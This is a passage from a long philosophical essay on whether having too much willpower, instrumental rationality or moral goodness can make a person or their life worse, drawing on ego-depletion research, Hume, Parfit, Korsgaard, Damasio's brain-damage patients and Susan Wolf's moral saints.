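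People who had done the harder tasks found them much more effortful, so in that respect the procedure worked. Yet they did hardly any worse afterwards (*d* = 0.06, again not significantly different from zero). The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.3. These figures exclude 30% of the participants, under rules the researchers had set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was significant but still tiny, at 0.08. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), with 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, also found a small effect, of 0.10.

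In the study by Vohs and colleagues, participants who did the harder tasks were only slightly more tired than the others, which may be why the effect was so small. *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a much longer first task. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes looking away from a target whenever it appeared, and then took a test of holding back a response. Across 14 samples totalling 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation between samples.

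Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who has long criticised the theory, accepts this result but thinks it shows ordinary tiredness. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that the original theory was about a special resource that a few minutes of resisting biscuits could drain, and that the new experiment doesn't support the many older studies based on such brief tasks. According to the leading theories of fatigue, tired people can still make an effort but are less willing to. The theory's defenders have also revised it. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that supports the theory, says that people conserve their energy rather than exhaust it, although it still links that energy to glucose. It also calls the effect's replicability well established, which seems too strong except for long, tiring tasks.

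So the post was probably wrong about glucose and right that long effort makes later self-control worse. Its main argument is stronger if willpower isn't a supply that runs out. If it were, failures would depend mostly on what a person had done earlier that day, and good plans would fail about as often as bad ones. If tired people are only less willing to make an effort, their failures can depend on how unpleasant the effort is and what they expect to get from it, so a painful and pointless plan should fail sooner. But tiredness affects good plans too. Patients would clearly benefit from unfailing willpower in two of Inzlicht's examples: doctors who prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day, and medical staff who clean their hands less often towards the end of a twelve-hour shift.

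### Self-control and overcontrol

In *Too Much Self-Control?* (2024), the philosopher Hannah Altehenger asks whether anything is wrong with being a person who uses self-control often and nearly always succeeds, even when her goals are harmless. She sets aside cases in which the goal is harmful, such as a torturer who suppresses her pity to carry on, or a teenager who forces herself to get over her dislike of smoking to join the popular crowd. Altehenger agrees that it would be better if these people had less self-control, but she thinks the same is true of intelligence and charm.

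The usual reason for thinking so is that such people seem rigid, and Altehenger describes five ways they might be. Some live by routine, with laundry every Saturday night and Thai food every Thursday. Others plan everything. Michael Brownstein (2018), in *Self-Control and Overcontrol*, gives himself as an example: his daily lists at school included waking up, and he now tries to pencil in some spontaneity three Thursdays ahead. A third type deliberates too much, like Brownstein's example of Alfred. When Alfred's wife suggests ice cream for dinner, he ruins the moment by replying that the groceries will spoil, that ice cream is bad for cholesterol and that the children may be angry if their parents finish it. A fourth type never shows their feelings. The fifth always chooses a future benefit over a present pleasure, and so saves for a retirement they never enjoy.

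Altehenger argues that these people may not be showing self-control at all. Self-control means intervening in one's own motivation in order to act differently from how one otherwise would. But a person with rigid habits finds it easy to keep to them, and would have to make an effort to skip laundry night. Alfred may not even want the ice cream. He may be somewhat obsessive, or frightened about his health. Social anxiety can explain why people hide their feelings, and guilt or the pain of parting with money can explain why they never enjoy themselves. If so, the remedy may be more self-control, which can also work against fear, guilt and the urge to make another list.

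A commenter on *When Willpower Attacks* had made a similar point in 2009, in reply to the suggestion that obsessive-compulsive disorder is an excess of willpower. The commenter argued that someone with the disorder washes her hands again by default and would need extraordinary willpower not to.

Altehenger also cites experiments in which people committed themselves in advance to a massage or an expensive dinner so that they would not choose something sensible instead. In *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz report field experiments at a shopping mall and over Thanksgiving, in which people bought more pleasurable things and fewer practical ones when they thought about what they would regret in the long run. This suggests that taking a long view does not always favour frugality, although a marketing study of shoppers is limited evidence about how to live well.

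The argument is persuasive about Alfred as Altehenger imagines him. But suppose another Alfred longs for the ice cream, overrules himself and eats the vegetables, and does the same whenever anyone suggests something unplanned. He constantly uses self-control and always succeeds, yet his life is grim. Altehenger discusses a person like this, whose goal is to become someone who always chooses work over pleasure. She answers that the trouble comes from this peculiar goal, which makes it another case of misuse.

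This answer makes her position hard to refute. She counts an act as successful self-control only if it serves the agent's own goals. If a rigid life is effortless, she can say that it doesn't involve self-control, and if it takes effort, she can blame the goal. Her claim that there is nothing intrinsically wrong with great self-control is then close to being true by definition, like the claim that nobody can be too courageous. Evidence could still test her guess that fear and obsession cause most overcontrol. She accepts that years of practice may have made the rigid response easy, and that some people may come to enjoy thrift or list-making so much that it becomes an obsession, though she suspects that they already had an obsessive streak. These side effects matter to anyone asking what happens to people who keep increasing their willpower, even if nothing intrinsic to self-control is to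 blame.

Clinicians who treat overcontrol report that highly overcontrolled people struggle with change, hide their emotions and often become lonely (Medical Xpress, 2023). They say many existing therapies do not help because they teach self-control to people who already control themselves too much. If Altehenger is right, though, more self-control should help these people. She could reply that the therapies train the wrong kind of self-control and that overcontrolled people need practice in overriding their inhibitions rather than their impulses, which a trial could test.

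Jeanette Kennett, whose *Agency and Responsibility* (2001) Altehenger quotes, thinks the best amount of self-control lies between too little and too much. Her example of excess is an earnest person who reviews all her reasons whenever temptation threatens her judgement, even on trivial matters, and who therefore lacks spontaneity and a sense of proportion. Kennett also describes people who become narrow and timid because they arrange their whole lives to avoid temptation. But these timid people are afraid that their willpower will fail, and someone whose willpower never failed could walk past a cake shop without a plan. Kennett's description seems to fit people who have a good deal of self-control but don't trust it, and it may not apply to people with the maximum amount.

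Brownstein's objection extends to the maximum. He rejects a well-known positive psychology handbook's claim that having too much self-control has no true disadvantage, and he thinks it is valuable to occasionally act in a pointedly uncontrolled way. A person with unfailing willpower can still say yes to ice cream when it conflicts with none of her goals, and she can even decide to be less careful. But she cannot act against a decision she still stands by, so the question is whether anything valuable ever comes of doing that.

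### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

Jonathan Bennett's paper *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) describes a case in which something valuable depends on willpower failing. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim, a slave, escape down the river on a raft. As they get close to free territory, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He has grown up among slave owners and believes that Jim is the property of Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He decides to give Jim up and paddles off to do it. When two men looking for runaway slaves ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says that the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness.

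Huck never concludes that slavery is wrong. All the arguments he can think of are for handing Jim over, and only his sympathy for a friend weighs against it. With the same beliefs and sympathy but unfailing willpower, he would have sent Jim back to slavery. Changing that one trait would have made him much worse for someone else.

Bennett's example of resolve is Heinrich Himmler, who organised the murder of the Jews. In a 1943 speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for having stood among heaps of corpses and remained decent, and said that this had made them hard. Bennett thought Himmler felt some sympathy for his victims but overcame it for the sake of an evil morality. He also cited Himmler's masseur, Felix Kersten, who reported that Himmler suffered from severe stomach convulsions. The speech is poor evidence of what Himmler felt, because a murderer who claims to have overcome his pity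 is also claiming credit for doing so. But if Bennett was right, Himmler might have killed fewer people if his will had been weaker.

Bennett advised people to live by their principles but to check them against their sympathies from time to time. Sympathy can also mislead. When a sick child screams and clings to its mother, she may want to keep the doctor away out of sympathy, and she needs resolve to hand the child over. Nor does evil always need willpower. Bennett's remaining case, the eighteenth-century preacher Jonathan Edwards, approved of the eternal torment of the damned and seems to have had no pity to overcome.

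In the symbols used above, Huck has many bad plans about slavery (a high *p*) and a sympathy for Jim that defeats them (a high *b*), while the mother has a plan she should not abandon. Altehenger would call Himmler's resolve a misuse of self-control, and that seems right. The description fits Huck's resolve awkwardly, because he is trying to do his duty and has no idea that his goal is harmful. Resolving to use his willpower well would not be enough to keep him from misusing it.

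Philosophers call Huck's kind of weakness inverse akrasia, because he acts against his own best judgement and does better as a result. Kennett argues from such cases that if emotions sometimes show what is valuable when judgement does not, a person who never acts against her judgement loses a source of evidence that it is mistaken. Altehenger replies that a person can learn from an emotion without giving in to it. She can notice that she is strongly reluctant, think again and change her mind. This works for people who already regard their feelings as possible evidence, but Huck did think again and still found no argument on Jim's side.

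Some values may also be hard to discover without trying them. A member of a strict religious cult might learn that dancing is innocent fun only because her self-control fails one evening and she goes to a dance. Altehenger accepts that perfect self-control could prevent this discovery, but she puts most of the blame on the woman's rigid values. She adds that self-control can also lead to discoveries, as when someone with social anxiety makes herself join a mushroom hunt and finds that she loves it.

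Both examples are plausible, but the anxious woman already thought the mushroom hunt was worth trying. Self-control helps people explore options they already accept, whereas a lapse can lead them to try something they have ruled out. With unfailing willpower, the cult member will go to the dance only if something else changes her mind first. How much she loses depends on how wrong she is and how willing she is to listen to other people.

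### People with high self-control

Psychologists have looked for a point at which more self-control makes people worse off. June Tangney, Roy Baumeister and Angie Boone (2004) gave a new self-control questionnaire to about 600 undergraduates in two studies. Students with higher scores had better grades, higher self-esteem, better relationships and less trouble with alcohol and binge eating. The researchers tested whether these benefits reversed at high scores and found no sign of it. Altehenger quotes their finding that symptoms of eating disorders and obsessive-compulsive tendencies also kept falling as self-control rose, as she would expect if overcontrol comes from something other than high self-control.

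Christopher Wiese and colleagues (2017) looked specifically for a downturn in happiness at high levels of self-control. Their six studies of about 5,300 people used questionnaires, ratings by other people, and reports participants made during the day. Happiness rose with self-control, with little evidence of a downturn. Altehenger also quotes their suggestion that perfectionism and obsessive-compulsive tendencies may be signs of less self-control.

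This counts against the idea that self-control becomes harmful somewhere in the ordinary human range. The studies do not show that self-control causes the benefits, since happy people may find it easier to control themselves. They also include few people with very high scores. Vohs and colleagues gave participants a short version of Tangney's questionnaire, and the average score was 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.63. A perfect score is therefore 2.8 standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 400 would score that high, so a sample of 5,000 would contain about a dozen.

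It is also doubtful that the questionnaires measure willpower. People with high scores spend less time than others restraining their desires, according to the University of Illinois' *Conscientiousness, not willpower, is a reliable predictor of success* (2024), even though one item in the short version is "I am good at resisting temptation". The benefits may come from other parts of the trait that belong to conscientiousness, such as industriousness. Altehenger's question was about people who exercise self-control frequently, and high scorers seem to exercise it rarely. Their good health and grades therefore support her less than they appear to, and are no better as evidence about a person whose willpower never fails.

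*Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, 2026) moves further from the picture of constant resistance by describing trait self-control as strategic indulgence. It examines whether people act on a desire according to how much it conflicts with their other goals at that moment. This follows Angela Duckworth's idea that self-controlled people arrange their surroundings in advance so that fewer conflicts arise. Someone good at strategic indulgence would eat the ice cream on most evenings when nothing counts against it, which is the opposite of what Alfred does.

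Self-control may still have drawbacks that measures of happiness and grades miss. Good Medicine's *Self-control* quotes a review by Baumeister and a colleague on the trait's possible downsides. In one study they discuss, researchers prompted people over seven days to write down their thoughts, and those with high self-control were less likely to mention any feeling, good or bad. The review notes that this could be a benefit as well as a drawback. Brownstein adds that the rewards of self-control depend on a person's race and social position, so its value to a successful undergraduate may be a poor guide to its value for everyone.

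No one knows how to raise willpower far enough to find out what happens. Inzlicht, who also worked on the research that the University of Illinois reported, says training sometimes produces short-term gains, but people usually drift back to where they started.

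## Reasoning without feeling, and where motivation comes from

A person with unfailing willpower carries out her bad plans as reliably as her good ones, so it seems that she needs to reason better. But "rational" can describe either someone with perfect instrumental rationality, who always chooses the means that best serve her ends, whatever those ends are, or someone who reasons without emotion. Fiction often gives both qualities to one character, such as Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, but a person can have either one without the other. A furious woman could choose the best means of revenge, and a man who feels nothing could be hopeless at planning his week.

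### Hume's argument

In the *Treatise*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. Arithmetic doesn't motivate anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Knowledge of causes doesn't motivate by itself either. Someone who expects pain from a thing feels an aversion to it, and reasoning extends the aversion to whatever would cause that thing. But if she cares about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that they are connected won't affect what she does.

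Hume then argued that reason cannot oppose a passion, which was his word for any desire or emotion. Only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason produces none. Reason also cannot show that a passion such as anger is false, because a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent the world, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. A passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve her end, and even then the fault is strictly in the belief. Hume therefore wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On his view, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to accept total ruin to spare a stranger slight unease.

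According to Hume, people mistake some passions for reason because those passions are calm. Benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children often guide people without much noticeable feeling. He thought that what we call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones. On this view, a woman with unfailing willpower is always ruled by her calm desires, not by reason.

If Hume was right, the effect of maximising rationality depends on what happens to the passions. Suppose Anna's reasoning improves and nothing else changes. She keeps her affection for the crew and loses only the desires that rested on mistakes, such as the wish to reach a dinghy she mistook for a drowning man. If reasoning instead replaced her passions, she would know how to sail to any harbour but would not want to reach one. An agent with only reason may therefore care about nothing, but she would be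 inert because she had no desires, and would be just as inert if she reasoned badly.

### The coherent Caligula

Better reasoning causes a different problem when the passions are cruel. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer. His cruelty rests on no false belief, his aims never conflict, and he always finds the most effective means. The real emperor was probably nothing like this, since ancient historians describe him as impulsive and vain. Gibbard's Caligula would be patient, hiding his aim from anyone who could stop him and looking after his health so that he could keep making people suffer.

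This Caligula is a superb agent but terrible for others. It is less clear whether he is bad for himself, since he gets what he wants. His cruelty does not come from his rationality, but it becomes more effective as he becomes more rational, just as coolness makes Kant's villain more effective.

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the view that a person's reasons ultimately depend on what that person values. It follows that Caligula has reason to torture people. Street accepts this, but argues that people underestimate how strange he would be. They tend to picture someone with some ordinary attachments, who would therefore have reasons to stop. Other people can also have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up, because their reasons depend on their values rather than his.

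Derek Parfit thought that a desire can be irrational even if it isn't based on a factual mistake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, though he knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day and that he will mind it when it comes.

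Something seems wrong with this man, but it may not be the desire itself. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that disagrees with Street, reports her point that if his preferences change at midnight, he is effectively in conflict with himself. On Monday he arranges to suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he regrets it. A follower of Hume can object to this conflict without calling either desire irrational. Caligula has no such conflict, so the case against him has to be different.

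(Parfit's example also appears in a debate about artificial intelligence. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses it to question the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If indifference to Tuesdays is a mistake, a sufficiently intelligent agent might notice and correct it.)

### Whether reasons can move people

Hume's opponents can agree that nobody acts without a desire, as Thomas Nagel did in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). But Nagel pointed out that some desires exist because a person has recognised a reason. Suppose Maria will be working in Rome next spring. She sees that she will need Italian then, so she wants to take lessons now. She doesn't enjoy lessons and has no present craving to speak Italian. Her desire to learn follows from her judgement that she has a reason to, so the desire can't be the source of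 the reason. Nagel thought that Maria is moved by her understanding that the woman in Rome will be herself, and will be just as real as she is now. He thought altruism similarly depends on recognising oneself as only one person among others who are equally real.

A follower of Hume will say that Maria had a calm desire for her future good all along. This is hard to refute, because one can always suppose a calm desire that fits whatever she does. It is equally hard to prove, because a follower of Nagel can always suppose that she responded to a reason.

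Christine Korsgaard's argument is harder to answer because it starts from the kind of reasoning that Hume's followers accept. Suppose Tom has toothache, wants it to stop and believes that only a dentist can stop it, but feels no inclination to go. He isn't afraid, and he has nothing else to do. Most people would call Tom irrational, yet he has made no false judgement, so it is unclear how Hume could agree. Wanting the pain to stop is also not the same as wanting to see a dentist. Something has to explain why a person who wants an end becomes motivated to take the means, and in a rational person it seems to be the recognition that one is the means to the other. If that recognition can motivate people, so can reasoning. Hume's followers can reply that, as a matter of psychology, motivation simply spreads from ends to means in most people, but that would make Tom unusual rather than irrational.

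I think Korsgaard is probably right about Tom. If so, perfect instrumental rationality would already include the ability to respond to a reason, and we couldn't rule out other kinds of reasons in advance. But showing that Tom has a reason to go to the dentist falls far short of showing that he has moral reasons.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tried to show that consistency requires people who value anything to value one another. Caligula treats torture as worth doing because he has chosen it. Korsgaard argued that he can't consistently do this without valuing himself as a being who acts for reasons, and that he must therefore value his victims, who are beings of the same kind. *Contingency in Korsgaard's Metaethics* (Baker 2016) explains that the argument is meant to apply to anyone who values anything at all, but not to a person who values nothing. Baker thinks it also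 fails for some people who do value things. The weakest step is probably the one from valuing himself to valuing others, because Caligula can agree that each victim must value herself without valuing her himself.

Parfit's answer in *On What Matters* (2011) is that the fact that something would be agony is itself a reason to avoid it, whatever a person values. If reasons came only from desires, a man who thought carefully about all the facts and still had no desire to avoid future agony would have no reason to avoid it, which Parfit found incredible. On his view, a fully rational person responds to the reasons there are. Other people's agony presumably gives us reasons too, in which case Caligula is not fully rational.

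This is a plausible view of reasons, but it changes which trait is being maximised. Gibbard's Caligula is as rational as anyone could be in the instrumental sense. Rationality in Parfit's sense includes caring about the right things, so it is a virtue, much like Aristotle's prudence. Nobody can have too much of it, for the same reason that nobody can be too courageous.

### Which desires would survive full information?

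Richard Brandt proposed a test for rational desires that needs no reasons beyond a person's own desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings all the relevant facts to mind. Someone who went hungry as a child might hoard food as an adult. The urge is irrational if picturing their full larder often enough would make it fade, but rational for them if it would persist.

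Brandt claimed that benevolence would survive in fully rational people. Adrian Piper explains Brandt's reasoning in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. In their second year, children begin to share the emotions other people show and to dislike it when others are distressed. Brandt thought these responses were inborn, because they appear before children could have learned them, and that appearing so early makes them hard to extinguish. In a fully rational person, they would extend to the future of the people she cares about, and to later generations as much as to her own. If he is right, maximal rationality would leave most people kind and extend their kindness further.

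Piper doubts several of these steps. The claim that whatever appears in the second year is inborn is controversial. Brandt also defined benevolence as a desire to maximise other people's happiness, and a person can share someone's distress without having that desire. Most importantly, the result depends on facts about each person. Benevolence would be irrational for anyone who lost it through the therapy, and Caligula's cruelty would be rational for him if it survived the therapy.

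The test may also remove desires for no good reason. A medical student might lose the wish to be a surgeon after vividly picturing enough operations, without learning anything that counts against the career. People could lose their benevolence the same way, given how bad Singer's volunteers felt after they practised sharing other people's pain. Nobody has carried out Brandt's therapy in full, so his claim about benevolence is a guess.

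### Elliot and the card game

Neurologists have studied people who lost much of their feeling but kept most of their knowledge. Antonio Damasio described one of them, whom he called Elliot, in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had a family and a good job before surgeons removed a brain tumour, along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Afterwards he still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he could spend an afternoon at work deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or subject. He lost his job, went into business with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt and divorced twice. Elliot told Damasio all this calmly, and said that things that used to move him no longer did. In the laboratory he could think of many ways to handle a social problem and say where each would lead, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

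*Emotion-based learning* describes other patients with damage similar to Elliot's and normal intelligence who repeatedly enter unsuitable relationships and business deals, often losing their careers and savings. These cases show that normal reasoning can be of little use when feeling is missing. They are not examples of maximal reasoning, since the damage did not improve the patients' ability to reason.

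Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out well or badly, the brain links that sort of option to the bodily feeling that followed. When the person next considers a similar option, the feeling returns, either as a conscious gut feeling or outside awareness. This lets her drop most bad options at once and reason about the few that remain. Elliot had no such feelings, so he had to treat every option as open.

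Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, set out the first ten cards of each deck:

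| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | –$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | –$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players and patients with damage like Elliot's both preferred decks A and B at first. The healthy players gradually moved to C and D, but the patients stayed with A and B, which were losing them money. The researchers also measured how much the players' skin sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more before taking a card from a bad deck, but the patients did not. According to *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making*, the patients kept choosing badly even though they said they knew the bad decks were riskier and paid less.

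*Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes how Bechara and colleagues tested whether the patients simply loved large wins or ignored losses. They used a version of the game in which the losses came immediately and the wins came later. Healthy players again learned to choose the good decks and the patients again did not, which suggests that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, whether wins or losses.

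In 1997 the researchers made a stronger claim, that a feeling seemed to guide healthy players to good choices before they could say which decks were good. The researchers had stopped the players after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what they knew and felt about the game.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that these questions were too vague to reveal what players knew. They asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result and say which they would choose if they could keep only one. At every stage, most students could identify one of the two decks that had paid best so far, and they did so more reliably than they chose those decks in play. Almost everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice, so their success could be explained without unconscious feeling.

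Bechara and colleagues (2005) replied that the new experiment had included no patients and had not measured sweating. They also argued that emotion may matter most between knowing what to do and doing it. This fits the patients well, since some knew which decks were bad, but accepting it means giving up much of what made the 1997 claim interesting, the idea that feeling comes before knowledge.

Other experiments cast doubt on what the game measures. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked best at the start, and their patients then played about as well as healthy people. The patients' difficulty may therefore be in changing a preference they have already formed. Heims and colleagues (2004) found that people whose nervous systems no longer produced normal bodily responses, such as sweating, also played normally. This counts against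 any version of the hypothesis that requires signals from the body itself, although Damasio allowed that the brain can simulate them.

Healthy players are also less far-sighted than the original account suggests. Chiu and colleagues reexamined Maia and McClelland's data. In the group that answered the original questions, players took an average of 27 of their 100 cards from deck B and only 14 from deck A. Both decks lose the same amount in the long run, but B wins nine times out of ten. These players had healthy emotions, yet they chose the good decks only 59% of the time.

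Elliot's ruined life is better evidence that people need feeling than the card game is. The game shows that people with similar brain damage make certain bad choices, but not why they make them.

### When less feeling helps

Damasio also had a patient who drove more safely on ice because he felt less. On the way to the laboratory, the man saw other drivers panic, brake and skid. He remembered not to brake on ice, steered gently and got across. By Damasio's account, the same man then spent about half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment, and cheerfully accepted the one Damasio picked.

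In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues designed a game in which a lack of fear should help players earn more. Each player started with $20 and decided 20 times whether to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. A winning bet returned $2.50, and a losing one returned nothing. A bet was therefore worth $1.25 on average, and someone who bet every time had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

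Fifteen patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in 84% of rounds, compared with 58% for nineteen healthy people and 61% for seven patients with damage elsewhere. The difference was largest after a loss, when the first group bet 85% of the time and the healthy players 41%. Average winnings were $25.70 for the first group, $22.80 for the healthy players and $20.07 for the other patients. Luck affected the winnings, since players who bet at those rates should expect about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00. The betting rates are therefore better evidence than the winnings.

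The patients with emotional damage had all done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. Shiv and colleagues point out that the odds were known in the coin game and unknown in the card game, but they leave open whether this is why feeling helped in the card game and hurt in the coin game. A simpler explanation is that the patients take risks in both games, and risk pays only in the coin game. If a winning toss had paid $1.50, a $1 bet would have returned 75 cents on average, and a player who kept betting after every loss would have looked foolish.

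A more recent case is harder to explain by boldness alone. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage*, tested a man they call MJ, who has damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of his brain. In each round he chose one of two options and then decided how much to bet on it. MJ won £114, more than any of the other 49 participants, while healthy participants won £14 on average. He did not pick winning options significantly more often than they did. He won more because he bet heavily when he was likely to win, and he was less influenced by his previous bet than others were by theirs.

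So MJ was more rational than anyone else at this task. But he can take more than half an hour to choose from a menu, shows reduced empathy and sometimes loses his temper for up to an hour over very little. He is only one person, and 16 patients with damage on one side of the brain won no more than healthy people. His temper shows that this kind of damage does not simply remove emotion.

In a Stanford GSB (2005) article about the coin game, Shiv stressed that patients with such damage typically lose their jobs and friends. Volz and Hertwig (2016) conclude that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and that how reasonable their influence is depends on how well they fit the environment. This seems right, and it means that removing emotion from a person's reasoning will improve her decisions in some environments and worsen them in others. In ordinary life, it apparently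 worsens them more often than it improves them.

### Moral judgement after brain damage

The same kind of damage changes how people answer some moral questions. Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave 50 imaginary scenarios to six patients with severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and compared their answers with those of 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain (*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, 2007).

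The groups did not differ on questions without moral content, or on moral questions in which the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. They also agreed when direct harm had little justification. Every patient rejected abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The groups differed on 13 scenarios in which direct harm would save others, such as smothering one's baby to save several people. The odds that a patient would accept the harm were 4.7 times those of a healthy person. If a third of healthy people accepted it, for example, about 70% of patients would.

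Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still know the usual moral rules, including those against harm and in favour of saving lives, but lack the emotional reaction that normally settles a conflict between them. Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one with the best total result, might instead conclude that the patients see more clearly because feeling no longer gets in the way. Later studies make this reading less plausible. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with this damage tend to judge acts by their outcomes and overlook the intentions behind them, so they misjudge attempted murders and accidents.

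People without brain damage can reach utilitarian answers in more than one way. *Cold or calculating?* describes the utilitarians' own view, that they get there by examining their gut reactions critically. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reports some evidence for this, since people with greater working memory give such answers more often. But its own finding is that people with little concern for others also give them more often. So someone who would smother the baby may have reasoned more carefully or may have cared less about the harm, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

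The patients are not generally unemotional or calculating, either. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers another a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Koenigs and colleagues note that patients with this damage refuse unfair offers unusually often, apparently out of anger.

### Rational fools and the cost of thinking

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen criticised economists for giving each person a single ranking of all possible outcomes and using it to represent her interests, her welfare and what she will choose. A person who fitted this description could be perfectly consistent, but Sen thought she would also be something of a fool. In one of his examples, a stranger asks a local man the way to the railway station. The local man points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter for him on the way. The stranger agrees, intending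 to open the letter and see if it contains anything valuable.

Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and you feel better if you succeed. If knowing about it makes you feel no worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose what they expect to be worse for themselves, so you can no longer tell from their choices what is good for them. The stranger and the local man both lack commitment, and together they ruin a simple exchange.

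One can answer that instrumental rationality does not require selfishness. A perfectly rational person who had keeping her promises as an end would post the letter. This is a good answer, but anyone who gives it concedes Sen's main point. The stranger needs commitments rather than better reasoning, and being good at choosing means will not supply them.

An agent without feeling may also struggle with the reasoning itself. In *Can a Rational Agent Afford to Be Affectless?*, a paper on designing artificial agents, Lisetti and Gmytrasiewicz (2002) give the standard account of rational choice. The agent lists the possible outcomes of each act open to her, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each act, and chooses the act with the highest total. They point out that this can take a great deal of computation, especially when other agents' knowledge matters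 too, so the agent needs some way to manage her limited resources. They suggest that emotions do this for people.

Calculation alone cannot determine when to stop thinking about a choice. Suppose the best dish on a menu is worth at most £3 more to a diner than the worst, and a minute of her evening is worth 50p. Half an hour of thought costs her £15 and can't gain her more than £3. She should stop when another minute would improve her choice by less than 50p. But if every decision to stop needed a calculation, she would never order, because estimating how much another minute would help also takes thought, and she would have to calculate how long to spend on that estimate, and so on.

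A being that could calculate everything instantly and without effort would escape this problem. Everyone else has to stop calculating at some point without having worked out that it is the best point to stop. A timer could stop them as well as a feeling could, but it would allow the same three minutes for choosing a dish as for a decision about marriage. Boredom and worry vary roughly with what is at stake, and that sensitivity may be part of what Elliot lost.

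### Are bad decisions ever rational?

One possible objection to all these cases is that an agent who decides badly is, by definition, not maximally rational. Elliot wasted an afternoon on his documents, whereas a perfectly rational man would have seen that the order hardly mattered and tossed a coin. If feelings help people make good decisions, a perfectly rational person would take them into account, and would try to recover them if she lost them.

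This does show that neither Elliot nor the diner who thinks for half an hour is an example of too much rationality. Both fall short of the instrumental standard because they put more time and effort into the decision than it is worth to them. The standard also corrects the popular picture of the rational person, since it implies that Mr Spock would often be irrational to ignore his feelings.

Because the reply is true by definition, it gives no information about what happens when people reason more or feel less. For raw traits, such as how long someone deliberates or how strongly they react to a loss, the results are mixed. MJ's damage seems to have improved his betting but made it hard for him to choose from a menu.

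The reply also fails for an agent with no goals. If Elliot had cared about nothing, he would not have wasted his afternoon by the standards of instrumental rationality.

It doesn't exclude Caligula either, because he decides very well by his own standards. To exclude him, its defender would have to say, as Parfit did, that rational people also have the right aims. Caligula could then become more rational only by coming to care about his victims, not by getting better at pursuing his present aim.

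## Perfect moral goodness

If Caligula's fault lies in his aims, an agent with perfectly good aims should not share it. Moral goodness therefore seems to be the one trait nobody can have too much of. Kant thought that only a good will is good without qualification, and Hume noticed that people who call a man "too good" still admire him.

The philosopher Susan Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, set no upper limit on how morally good a person can be, but argued that being as good as possible makes for a poor sort of life. She did not know whether there were any moral saints, she wrote, but she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were among them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

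1. Every action of a moral saint is as morally good as possible, which requires a life dominated by a commitment to other people's welfare.
2. Such a life leaves no room to develop non-moral interests, skills and traits of character for their own sake.
3. Some of these are real excellences, which it is good for a person to have.
4. It is at least as good for a person to strive for a life that includes them as to strive for sainthood.
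5. So moral perfection is not an ideal that everyone has most reason to strive for.

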